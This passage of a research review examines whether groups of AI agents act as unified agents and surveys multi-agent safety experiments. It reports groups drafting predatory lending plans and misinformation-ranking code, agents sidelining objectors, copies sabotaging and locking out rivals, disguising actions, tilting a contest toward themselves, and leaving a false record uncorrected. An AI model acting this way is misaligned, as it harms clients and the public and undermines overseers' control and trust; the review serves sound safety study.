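An example in Jørgensen and colleagues' appendix shows that giving every agent the same instructions does not guarantee a unified group. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff, which is 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. A single agent making both choices would always pick 1 and 1. But two agents can get stuck at 0 and 0, because either one would lower its payoff by switching alone. The pair fails the test because the detailed model, with two agents, allows two outcomes, while the simpler model, with one agent, allows only one.

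The pair passes if each agent instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice. So whether the two form one agent depends on both what they want and how they reason about each other. Copies of one language model might find this easier than unrelated agents would, though the example does not show that they do.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that can rule out group agency. If no member ever changes its policy in response to changes elsewhere, the group's policy cannot change either, so the group is not an agent in any interesting sense. A group whose members each carry out a fixed nightly chore is an example, because a combination of fixed policies is itself fixed. The result assumes that the simpler model distinguishes all the combinations of conditions that bear on the group's decision, and that each situation in the simpler model can be produced by some change in the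 detailed one.

The simpler model must keep apart situations that the agent treats differently, because otherwise the agent can appear to change its policy when it hasn't. Suppose an agent always deletes files in quiet hours and never in busy ones. If the model lumped all hours together, a month with more quiet hours would look like a change of policy, although the agent was following the same rule.

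This supports Drexler's view for services that are fixed functions, where it was already strongest, but is less reassuring about language-model agents. A model's weights usually stay the same during a job, but an agent that reads a new price list may plan very differently afterwards. An investigator could describe this change as one fixed policy reacting to new information or as a new policy, and the theorem applies only under the first description.

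### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Exact matches are rare outside small examples, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely a group approximates a single agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much pollution to allow. Citizen *i* in country *c* has the utility

*U* = *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²,

where *q* is the country's own pollution, *Q* is the world total, and *a*, *b* and *d* differ from citizen to citizen. In other words, citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from everyone's.

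The researchers then lowered *a* for many citizens by different amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. In the simpler model, each country was one agent with a utility of the same form. A neural network learned from 1,000 such changes how to translate a shift in the citizens' preferences into a shift in the country's. The researchers tested its predictions on 500 new changes and compared them with a baseline that always predicted the pollution levels from before any change.

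| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, payments make truthful reporting their best strategy, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. This total is Harsanyi's weighted sum with equal weights. Adding the citizens' utility formulas gives another formula of the same form, so each country is exactly one agent, and the small remaining error comes from fitting the network. Median voting doesn't guarantee this, but the countries that used it still behaved very much like agents.

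Under the random-dictator rule, one randomly chosen citizen decides for the whole country. The country is perfectly consistent on each draw because it has one person's preferences, but the next draw brings a different person. Treating the country as an agent with a stable goal made the predictions worse than assuming that nothing had changed. Part of this failure may come from the fitting, since Jørgensen and colleagues take it to show how hard the translation is to learn under this rule. Either way, whether the same citizens looked like one agent depended on the arbitration rule. This result is weak evidence of how often real groups will resemble agents, because the simulated citizens were perfectly rational and the researchers chose the form of the countries' goals in advance.

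### Goals that fit anything

Any behaviour fits some goal. A group that is indifferent between all outcomes can do anything without acting against its preferences, and a group that values doing exactly what it did has succeeded by definition. Drexler made this point about expected-utility maximisation, which an agent satisfies if it does nothing or acts only once. Jørgensen and colleagues accept this point and call an agent *non-trivial* only if its policy differs between at least two situations.

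That excludes a group that never adapts, but it doesn't exclude empty goals. A group that changed its policy erratically whenever anything else changed would still qualify if its goal were taken to be indifference. The definition also doesn't restrict how investigators translate changes in the members' circumstances, so a sufficiently contrived translation could produce a meaningless match. To guard against both problems, investigators should state a goal that rules out some behaviour and fix the translation before seeing the results.

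For the agents that deleted the backups, the candidate goal was the cheapest server set-up that passes the tests. An investigator could add a test that reads a backup and predict that the deletions will stop. They could also make backups free and predict that the group will cut another expense instead. If both predictions held, the investigator could reasonably treat the group as one agent with that goal, at least for changes of this kind. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest similar uses for groups of language models, such as checking whether two models meant to argue against each other are secretly cooperating, but they have not yet run the test on such a group.

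### Coordination without a candidate goal

The causal test needs somebody to propose a goal, but Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, developed a measure that needs only a record of the agents' actions and of some overall result. He gave groups of ten agents a game in which each agent guesses a whole number and the ten guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's guesses or know the size of their group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

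Identical agents do badly when their guesses must add up to a target. If the target is 260 and all ten agents guess 30, the total is 300. If they all then drop to 20, the total is 200, and they can keep alternating between too high and too low. They need to behave differently from one another, for example by having some hold their guesses while others adjust.

Riedl's measure rests on *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Some information exists only in combination. If two people each toss a coin, neither coin alone gives any clue to whether the two match, but both together settle it. Riedl calls information of this kind *synergy*, and looked for it between the agents' present guesses and the group's future. One of his scores is

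*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁),

where *V*ₜ is the group's error in round *t*, *X*ₖ,ₜ is agent *k*'s guess and *I* is mutual information. A positive score means that the group's present error predicts its next error better than the separate contributions of all the agents would explain. A negative score is harder to interpret, because the sum counts information that several agents share more than once. Riedl also measured synergy between pairs of agents, and how well the guesses of any three agents together predicted the next error. He compared the scores with those from scrambled records, in which he had mixed up the agents' identities or shifted their guesses in time.

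He ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, under each of three prompts. The plain prompt only explained the game. The persona prompt also gave each agent a name, an occupation and a personality. The third prompt added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

Synergy appeared under all three prompts, but only when Riedl pooled the groups. Only about 3.5 percent of single groups differed significantly from their scrambled records on the score *S*, no more than chance would produce, so *S* is a poor way to judge a single group. The clearest difference between prompts was that the guesses of three agents predicted the group's next error only when the agents had been told to think about the others. Agents with personas also settled into more distinct roles, and more so when they were also told to think about the others.

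Yet the groups won about equally often under all three prompts. Neither synergy nor overlap between the agents' information predicted success by itself, but groups with both did better. Three other large models gave broadly similar results, while the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to stop overshooting. One of the large models, Qwen3, sometimes got stuck in circular reasoning about what the other agents would do.

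One added sentence in a prompt can change how tightly a group is coupled, so a result for one prompt may not carry over to the same model with another. Agents can also be tightly coupled without sharing a goal. When the coder deletes the backups and the tester restores them, each action predicts the next, so a measure of predictability would score the pair highly even though they were working against each other. Riedl's measure can show that agents affect one another's behaviour in an organised way, but an investigator still has to propose a goal and intervene to find out what they are pursuing. Riedl also notes that he used only one game, and that his measure of synergy between pairs would miss patterns that involve more than two agents.

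### Beliefs that cannot all be true

List's first condition was that an agent represents its environment. A group can fail it even when each member's beliefs are consistent. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the example of one component that puts the chance of a Republican victory at 0.6 and another that puts the chance of a Democratic victory at 0.6. Each number is reasonable alone, but the two events exclude each other, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Someone who trusted both could pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the Republicans win and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if the Democrats win, spending $1.20 to collect at most one dollar.

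The majority that accepted a valid contract and a breach but rejected liability was similarly inconsistent, but here each question goes to a single specialist instead of a vote, as often happens when an orchestrator splits a task. In a more extreme case, four specialists each estimated the chance that the largest 2026 stock-market launch by an American AI start-up would come from a particular sector. No specialist knew that the four sectors covered every possibility, and their estimates added up to 2.50.

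Kotawala measures the inconsistency by the distance to the nearest consistent set of probabilities. If one of the two parties is certain to win and each is given a probability of 0.6, the nearest consistent probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, at a distance of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. He proves that whenever the questions given to different parts constrain one another, the parts can each give consistent answers that are inconsistent when combined.

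To measure how often mixing models produces inconsistent answers, Kotawala assembled 1,876 sets of answers to related questions, assigning each question at random to one of four mid-sized models. He had first corrected each model's own answers to be consistent, so any remaining conflict came from mixing the models. The sets were inconsistent 94 percent of the time when the questions covered a list of outcomes of which exactly one would happen, and 33 percent of the time when they covered two events and the chance of both happening. Replacing the four models with four separate runs of a single model still left between 22 and 60 percent of the average inconsistency.

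Several obvious remedies did not reliably remove the conflict. Giving the specialists web search results raised the average distance from 0.260 to 0.283. Telling them about the full list of outcomes helped on average, but 53 percent of cases stayed above Kotawala's threshold of 0.05. Asking another language model to reconcile the numbers left 15 percent of cases above the threshold and made 7 percent worse. A short calculation that moves the numbers to the nearest consistent set removed the conflict every time. Kotawala acknowledges that the comparison favoured the calculation, because he gave it an explicit list of the constraints, while the language models had to work them out from text.

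A panel of stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, was inconsistent in 97.8 percent of 268 cases, though by smaller amounts. But when a strong reasoning model acted as the planner and could question specialists repeatedly before answering, none of 200 cases was inconsistent. This setup used nearly seven calls per question instead of one. The result suggests that a capable orchestrator can make a group's answers consistent if it has a large enough call budget and a reason to check. The practical harm from inconsistency also depends on how the numbers are used. A bettor who divided money in proportion to the raw numbers did worse than one who used the corrected numbers, but betting strategies that removed the inconsistency themselves lost almost nothing.

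The calculation works only if somebody can list how the questions are related. One agent might report a 30 percent chance that a storage volume holds a backup, and another a 90 percent chance that the volume is safe to delete. These numbers conflict only if a volume with a backup is never safe to delete, which is the rule the company didn't write down. Consistent numbers can also be inaccurate. The calculation turns 0.6 and 0.6 into 0.5 and 0.5 even if one component has read every poll and the other has read none.

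## Experiments comparing a group's values with its members'

Researchers have recently compared single agents with groups running on the same model to find out whether grouping agents changes what they pursue. The comparisons used business advice, software, a word game and moral dilemmas.

### A consultancy and a software team

Shen, Zhu and colleagues built two simulated firms for *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026). The first is a consultancy that writes proposals for clients. Its agents are managers, specialists such as a cost analyst, and interns who each have one small task, such as searching the web. At every turn, each agent can email the agents on its contact list. A communication director writes the final proposal.

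Each of the consultancy's ten tasks is modelled on conduct that a different US federal agency alleged to be unlawful. In one, a bank wants to earn more from consumer loans. It mentions in its request that the most profitable customers are often poorer households and members of certain minorities, who refinance repeatedly or pay late fees. Countrywide, a real lender, paid $335 million to settle claims that it had charged minority borrowers more. Other clients want to sell more painkillers, lay off staff or open a car plant.

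In the second firm, which writes software, a project manager splits a specification into tickets and assigns them to coding agents. The agents work on shared files, and another coder must approve each finished piece. One task is to recommend 50 news articles that get as many views as possible, from a collection in which false stories tend to get more views. The other is to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

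Shen and colleagues give every result a business score and an ethics score, both scaled from 0 to 1. For the software, a computer runs the finished program on new data and measures views and misinformation, or cost and missed cases of sepsis. For the consultancy, seven language models from different providers grade each proposal from 1 to 7, and the researchers average the grades. The business grade includes originality, practicality and savings. The ethics grade follows principles adapted from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, including privacy and freedom from discrimination. Shen and colleagues ask whether a model that follows its developer's published rules when it works alone still follows them in a group. They don't claim to measure ethics in any wider sense.

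A group gets more chances to discuss a problem than a single agent, which could by itself change the result. The researchers therefore gave the single agent a list of the consultancy's roles and told it to simulate a discussion among them before writing. In the software tasks, they allowed the single agent extra rounds of work. They ran each consultancy task 15 times and each software task 50 times.

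### The gap, with and without refusals

The main results come from Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model released in 2025. On average, groups of Opus 4.1 agents scored higher on business and lower on ethics than a single agent did. In the consultancy, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher than the groups on the seven-point ethics scale.

In one run of the bank's request, for example, the single agent refused to help target vulnerable borrowers and suggested clearer fees and financial education instead. Its answer scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. A group proposed using data to find areas where households earned less than $45,000, then offering people there loans with an 18-month refinancing cycle. It also recommended paperwork to defend the plan against regulators. Its proposal scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

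Refusals account for only part of the gap in ethics scores between single agents and groups. They earn almost perfect scores, and single agents refuse more often, but when Shen and colleagues removed every refusal, a gap of 2.27 points remained, about 78 percent of the original. The single agent's other proposals averaged 5.75 for ethics. In the painkiller task, for example, proposals that engaged with the request averaged 5.16 from the single agent and 3.42 from the groups.

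Another possibility is that the grading models rewarded cautious wording. To check this, the researchers had people rate 74 of the proposals on a four-step scale without knowing which came from groups. They asked the raters to judge what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, however careful its language. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, the human ratings averaged 0.72 for the single agent and 0.38 for the groups, compared with the models' 0.85 and 0.42 for the same proposals. The gap in the human ratings was somewhat smaller but in the same direction, and leaving out the 14 refusals in the sample barely changed it.

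This supports the average difference well, but any one score less well. The ranks that people and models gave to individual proposals correlated at only 0.57. The raters were members of the public, and only one of them read each proposal, so the check can't show how much two people would have disagreed.

### How a limit gets lost

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and propose two main causes of what went wrong. One is task decomposition. Agents with broad roles in the consultancy raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their work without considering ethics. A single agent always saw the whole request and reasoned about its ethics.

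The other cause is that agents failed to pass on objections. When some agents in the consultancy objected to a plan or refused to work on it, others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. The communication director received contributions mainly from the agents still taking part, so the final proposal was unlikely to be a refusal. This could happen without any agent deciding to overrule the objectors, because each agent wrote to whoever was helping with its task.

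Objections that did get through often changed only the wording. Agents trained to be helpful tended to add caveats to another agent's harmful suggestion and leave the suggestion in place. The bank's compliance paperwork, for example, began as a response to ethical concerns and ended up protecting the plan.

The software team lost its limits differently. In one run of the news task, the group's documentation listed minimising misinformation as a goal, but a different agent had written code that gave each article the priority

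*p* = 0.7*m* + 0.3*c*,

where *m* is the program's estimate of how misleading the article is and *c* is its confidence. The program recommended the articles with the highest priority. With a confidence of 0.9, an article rated 0.9 for misinformation gets a priority of 0.90, while one rated 0.1 gets only 0.34. As a result, 88 percent of the recommended articles were misinformation, and together they drew 4.1 million views. The single agent's program multiplied each article's expected engagement by (1 − 0.7*m*), which penalises misleading articles. It recommended 20 percent misinformation and drew 2.7 million views. The specification allowed less than 5 percent, so both programs broke the limit, but only one had its sign reversed.

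The coding agents already reviewed one another's work, and Shen and colleagues report that simple interventions based on further review did not close the gap. The transcripts suggest that these failed because reviewers usually ran the existing tests and approved the ticket without checking whether it conflicted with their own work. In one run, a coder devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and sent it to the agent in charge of ranking. That agent had written a more balanced method, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. A reviewer that checks work against a ticket also can't notice a limit the project manager left out of it. Shen and colleagues suspect that reviewers may even do harm, because each agent relies on another to catch problems and examines its own work less carefully.

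These explanations are plausible, but transcripts can't show how much of the gap each one accounts for. If narrow tasks were the main cause, the group's structure should probably matter a good deal. Yet when the researchers sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and various chains of command, these features had little effect on the scores. The share of agents told to ignore ethics mattered more. Perhaps the versions were too similar, since they all divided the work among roles and left the final text to one agent. A stronger test would give every agent the full request, including all its limits, and measure how much of the gap disappeared.

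### The gap depends on the model

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. The table gives the single agent's lead in ethics on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Lead with Opus 4.1 | Lead with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

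In the consultancy and the sepsis task, the single agent's score hardly changed with the newer model, while the group's rose almost to the same level. The group also lost most of its business advantage, which fell from 0.550 to 0.062 in the consultancy. In the news task, the newer model raised both scores by about 0.21, so the gap stayed the same. Better training of the members can therefore improve a group greatly, but a higher score for the single agent doesn't guarantee that the gap will close. Even in the consultancy, a few groups using the newer model produced proposals for the car plant and for an election campaign that had very low ethics scores.

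Claude Sonnet 4 showed a large gap, as Opus 4.1 did, but two OpenAI models did not. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a group, so a group's score had less room to fall. Anthropic's constitution is a poor standard for another company's model, so the researchers also graded GPT-4.1 against principles from OpenAI's published specification, and again found differences in only some tasks. GPT-5-mini often failed to send its emails in the right format, and its groups did worse on business than the single agent.

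An earlier version was titled *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*. The later wording, "can be", fits these results better. In a summary of the study, Shen and colleagues accept that not every group is less ethical than a single agent.

### A game of matching words

The firms in that study had instructions, roles and clients, any of which could have influenced the outcome. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) removed nearly all of this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* to study interaction alone. In their naming game, a program repeatedly picks two agents at random from a group, and each chooses one of two words without seeing the other's choice. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points, whichever word they chose. If the words differ, both lose 50. Each agent's prompt contains the rules, its last five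 encounters and an instruction to maximise its own points, but not the group's size.

An agent's memory can be in only 1,365 states when there are two words and it holds up to five encounters. Flint and colleagues recorded each model's probability of choosing each word in every state, then used these probabilities to run simulations. This let them study groups far too large to run with a live model, and they checked that the simulations agreed closely with real runs. They used four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B) and eleven pairs of words with known social associations, such as "man" and "woman". All the agents in a group ran on the same model.

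An agent's individual preference is the word it favours before its first encounter. The group's preference is the word on which most runs settle. In groups of 24, interaction changed preferences in three ways:

- It amplified them. Agents with a preference for "Mexican" over "American" settled on "Mexican" even more often than their first choices would suggest.
- It created them. Agents with almost no initial preference between "White" and "African" usually settled on "African".
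- It reversed them. Agents that at first favoured "straight" over "gay" usually settled on "gay".

A toy calculation shows how two agents that each initially prefer word A can settle on word B more often than not. Suppose each agent first chooses A 60 percent of the time. If they match, they keep that word. After any round in which they differ, each chooses B 80 percent of the time in the next round. In the first round they match on A with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and on B with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. In the other 48 percent of cases they differ, and are then 16 times as likely to match on B (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) as on A (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). They therefore settle on B in about 61 percent of games. Testing each agent's first choice would not reveal this, because the result depends on how the agents respond to disagreement.

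In the standard mathematical version of the game, agents have fixed preferences, and interaction can only amplify them. Language models, however, respond to their recent encounters, and different models respond differently. For example, all four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but groups of QwQ and Phi settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

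The result also depended on the size of the group. GPT-4o groups settled on "African" in 60 percent of runs with three agents, 72 percent with ten, 98 percent with 100 and nearly all with 1,000. With Llama, the reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more. A few chance matches at the start can fill every agent's memory with the same word when the group is small, but in a larger group these accidents average out, and any consistent tendency in how agents respond to their encounters decides the result.

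Flint and colleagues describe very large groups with an equation. If *x*ₖ is the share of agents whose memory is in state *k*, then

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

Here *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent in state *i* moves to state *k* after it meets an agent in state *j*, and the sum covers all pairs of states. The first term counts agents that leave state *k*, and the second counts those that arrive. A consensus on one word is stable if a few dissenting memories die out, and unstable if they spread. For most combinations of model and words, one or both consensuses are stable. When both are, the starting conditions lead large groups to the same word every time. Large Llama groups never settled on either "less" or "more", because both consensuses were unstable.

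These results suggest that testing a group of three agents may not predict how a thousand will behave. But Flint and colleagues caution that they define "collective misalignment" only within the game, as a group's choice differing from its members' first preferences. This is not the same as misalignment with human values, and they make no claim about which word would be better. Every group that agrees on a word has done what its instructions rewarded. The agents also had no roles and could meet any other agent. In a version where they exchanged short reasons for their choices, preferences still appeared and grew stronger with group size, but no one has yet tested whether reversals occur there.

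### Moral dilemmas discussed in company

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, compared the moral judgements that models make alone and in groups. They gave six models dilemmas such as whether to push one person to their death to save five others. A model working alone rated the harmful act from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (acceptable). In groups, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, tried to reach a shared judgement and then each gave a final rating in private.

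Models gave higher ratings in groups than alone to acts that directly harmed one person to benefit others. Pooled across models, the odds of a rating above any given level were about 1.8 times as high in a group. Group size made no clear difference, except that GPT-4.1 shifted significantly only in groups of three. Groups did not shift significantly on impersonal dilemmas, where the harm is less direct, as when someone flips a switch to divert a danger from several people to one.

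Human groups show a similar shift, and in one recent study it happened because people paid more attention to consequences, not because they respected moral rules less. Keshmirian and colleagues used several questionnaires to test whether the same was true of language models, and the results differed by model. GPT-4.1 groups became more willing to break a rule when doing so gave the best result, while Llama 3.3 groups also became more accepting of some choices with worse results. The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the shift itself. When results were pooled across models, only one of the four kinds of dilemma in the main questionnaire on this point showed a change that was even barely significant.

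The groups also had six rounds to reconsider, while the solo model gave one considered rating, so the extra deliberation could explain part of the shift. Shen and colleagues controlled for this better by asking the single agent to simulate a discussion.

Copies of one model can evidently change their judgement through discussion, even when they all have the same task and see the whole dilemma. In the consultancy, by contrast, a limit was lost between agents with narrow tasks. The private ratings at the end of the discussions indicate that the members' own judgements had changed. However, rating a dilemma is very different from acting on it. People also disagree about the right answer to many of these dilemmas, so a higher score is a change in values but not clearly an error.

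### Tasks built to contain a conflict

The study of the two firms can't show how often groups go wrong in ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks where profit conflicts with a limit. In the software tasks, no program could fully satisfy both. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of new research, calls the absolute numbers "somewhat artificial" for this reason and because models graded the proposals. It rightly finds the emails that left out objecting agents harder to dismiss. They show one way a group can lose an objection, and this evidence doesn't depend on anyone's scoring.

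The instructions for grading business performance favour proposals that address the client's problem over those that turn to a more ethical one, so being "more effective" in the consultancy partly means doing what the client asked. An agent that offers the bank a fairer business model therefore loses business points for the same choice that wins it ethics points. The software scores avoid this problem because a computer counts the views and the missed cases. They also show a gap, with Opus 4.1 software teams of two, four and eight agents all scoring lower on ethics than single agents.

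The models are also old by late-2026 standards. Opus 4.5 had already closed most of the gap in two of the three settings, so the figures for Opus 4.1 are probably a poor guide to current groups. They are still evidence that a model can follow its developer's rules when working alone and break them in a group. Testers of newer models need to check for this separately.

Another experimenter had trouble producing any such failures. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a simulated service company where five agents deal with an outage at an important customer. The finance, engineering and operations agents each summarised the cause in terms of their own jobs, and later agents repeated the shortened versions. The company's records ended up showing the customer's compensation clock as stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough to trigger a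 credit and a review. All five agents received decisive evidence in the fifth round, but none corrected the record. A single agent handling the same scenario alone got the facts right.

The writer found this result only after several designs had failed. The agents stayed honest when the scenario looked like a test of lying, when they saw the serious evidence early, and when their prompts told them to revise outdated explanations. Some versions were also too easy because the agents shared a single memo and behaved like a group editing one note. Searching until something goes wrong proves that the failure is possible but overstates how common it is. The unsuccessful designs also suggest that agents mislead one another mostly when each has only part of the information and a narrow idea of its job, which is common in real companies.

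### A new goal or a missing limit

Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, gives two possible explanations for why a group behaves worse than its members would alone. Interaction may have made each member less aligned, or the group may itself be an agent that is less aligned than its members. The first explanation fits the moral dilemmas, where the members' private ratings changed. The consultancy and the software team suggest a third possibility, in which the members keep their values and the group has no goal of its own, but a limit known to one agent doesn't reach another.

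In the bank task, the client asked for higher profits from its most lucrative customers, and the group helped it get them without anyone needing to invent a new goal. The group followed the client's request more closely than the single agent that refused, but it was less aligned with the developer, whose rules the single agent had applied.

The reversed formula in the news task is even weaker evidence of an emergent goal. The formula has no term for views, although the group seems at first to have pursued them above all else. The coder may have misunderstood what the list was for, since sorting the most misleading articles to the top would make sense in a tool that helps moderators find them. The views would then have been a by-product, because false stories in this collection happened to be popular.

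An experimenter could test this by making false stories less popular than true ones. A group that pursued views would switch to true stories, while one that had made this mistake would keep recommending false ones. Similarly, if the bank's consultants were shown every limit and still found new ways to exploit poor borrowers, it would be more plausible that they had a goal of their own. Shen and colleagues compared outcomes on fixed tasks, which shows that a group chose differently but not what it would do if circumstances changed.

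The naming game comes closest to showing a preference that belongs to the group alone, since agents with no initial preference reliably settle on one word. A large group even returns to a stable consensus after a small disturbance. But each agent responds to its memory by a fixed rule, and the group can promote its word only by repeating it. By the test that Jørgensen and colleagues proposed, a combination of fixed rules like this is not an agent in any interesting sense. The group has a predictable preference but cannot find another way to satisfy it when the usual one stops working.

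## Experiments on conflict, collusion and failed coordination

Unlike the agents in the consultancy and the naming game, the three programming agents in Anthropic's experiment had a reason to fight one another. Each was told to rewrite the same program in a different language on a shared machine, and none knew at first about the others. The researchers had already seen similar behaviour in real use. They tested each model in 120 four-hour runs.

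### Three copies, three languages

Whichever model they ran on, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged their rivals', using more aggressive methods as the conflict went on, and some disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds:

- Force: one agent locks the others out.
- Passivity: all the agents but one refuse to take any further part.
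- Truce: all the agents agree on a way to end the conflict.
- Unsettled: the agents are still fighting when time runs out.

Most runs with the oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 runs (98 percent) ended in a truce.

Some runs with the Mythos models ended in a truce only after one agent had locked out the others, then restored their access and negotiated. An agent running on Mythos Preview, an earlier model, reasoned that revoking its rivals' access could harm real colleagues, but weighed this against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable. Anthropic found that agents did not simply get better at making peace as their other abilities improved, because a more capable agent can also use force sooner.

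If the agents reach a truce by stopping to ask for a human, none of the three users has a finished program, whereas force and passivity both leave one agent free to complete its job. The four outcomes are therefore a better description of how the agents treated one another than of how well they served their assigned goals. Stopping still seems right here, since the program's owner would probably want to hear about three contradictory orders before any agent completed one of them.

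The performance contests that some Mythos 5 agents held also count as truces. In one run, the agent assigned to the language Rust looked for a test that the others would accept as neutral but that Rust would probably win. In its reasoning, the agent called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to be seen choosing a convenient measure. The losing agents therefore dropped their users' instructions on terms that the winner had tried to tilt in its own favor and that no user had agreed to.

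### What causes a conflict

This experiment does not separate three possible causes: the instructions contradicted one another, the agents lacked information about one another, and some models were more disposed to escalate than others.

Only people could have removed the contradiction, by choosing one language or deciding whose order takes priority. However well an agent behaves, it can at most notice the contradiction and report it.

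The agents mistook one another for saboteurs partly because they did not know that the others had different orders. An agent whose work keeps disappearing may reasonably suspect an attacker. The researchers could test this explanation by adding a sentence to each prompt saying that two other agents have different orders. The orders would still conflict, but if the agents then went straight to their users, that would show that the missing information had caused most of the sabotage.

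The comparison between models is the best evidence about disposition, because every model faced the same contradictory orders and started with the same lack of information. Anthropic suspects that it matters whether a model considers what the others are trying to do and whether it is willing to stop and defer to a person. But information may account for part of the difference, because a more capable agent may work out sooner why its rivals keep undoing its work and so have less reason to retaliate.

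The coder and the tester in the server example could clash for the first two reasons even if neither is disposed to escalate. The planner gave them roles that conflict over old backups, and neither can see the other's role. Telling them about each other's roles might be enough for them to agree on which backups to keep. If it isn't, they need arbitration.

A neutral chairperson may not be enough to resolve a conflict between agents. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated 15 ways in which groups of agents can fail. In one simulation, agents with incompatible requirements had to agree on a plan, and an agent that only summarised the discussion could not break the deadlock. Groups also did worst when their roles were partly specified. Agents with clear roles followed instructions, and those with very vague roles sorted out the work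 themselves, but when roles were partly specified, the agents' attempts to adapt clashed with them.

### How groups fail on ordinary tasks

Conflict between agents seems to be rare unless experimenters set it up. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven popular systems for running groups of agents on tasks such as programming and mathematics. They collected 1,642 *traces*, records of what the agents wrote and did, and identified 14 types of failure in three classes. The percentages are shares of all failures found.

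| Class | Share | Types of failure |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
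| Checking the result | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

None of the 14 types is open conflict. The closest is ignoring another agent's input, at 1.9 percent. The middle class has a misleading name, since its largest type is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its own actions, which can also occur in an agent working alone.

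But these traces were unlikely to contain many conflicts between agents, because each system gave its agents parts of one job. The taxonomy also makes it easier to label symptoms than causes. If the coder agent keeps deleting the backups and the tester agent restores them five times, a reader might reasonably label the trace as repeated steps rather than conflict.

Later research has exposed other limits. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied the taxonomy to groups that had to estimate probabilities. Two cases fitted it. In one, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In the other, the later agents in a chain gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had any real evidence. A third case, in which the agents aligned their estimates around a midpoint, didn't fit any single type. The tests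 in *MAESTRO* (2026) showed that models differ in how they typically fail, and that language models asked to judge the same failed run may disagree about the cause. Such disagreement matters because Cemri and colleagues used a language model to label most of their traces.

A list of failures also isn't enough to predict when each will occur. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) argues that such a list can show that groups collude or drift, but not which rules, information or mix of agents is enough to cause either. Finding the cause takes experiments that change one of these factors at a time.

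*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes agents that fail through unreliability from agents that "fail competently" by pursuing their own goals skilfully. Most of the failure types in the table are forms of unreliability, which should become less common as models improve. The turf war was largely a competent failure, and greater skill alone could make such failures worse.

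### Avoiding collisions by working apart

Anthropic also gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent worked on its own machine and proposed changes to a shared codebase. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but the groups merged very few of them. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

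Groups running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes because their agents hardly worked together. The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in the files it worked on, so its changes had little to conflict with. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still merged most of their work. Telling the agents which teams to form or appointing one as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

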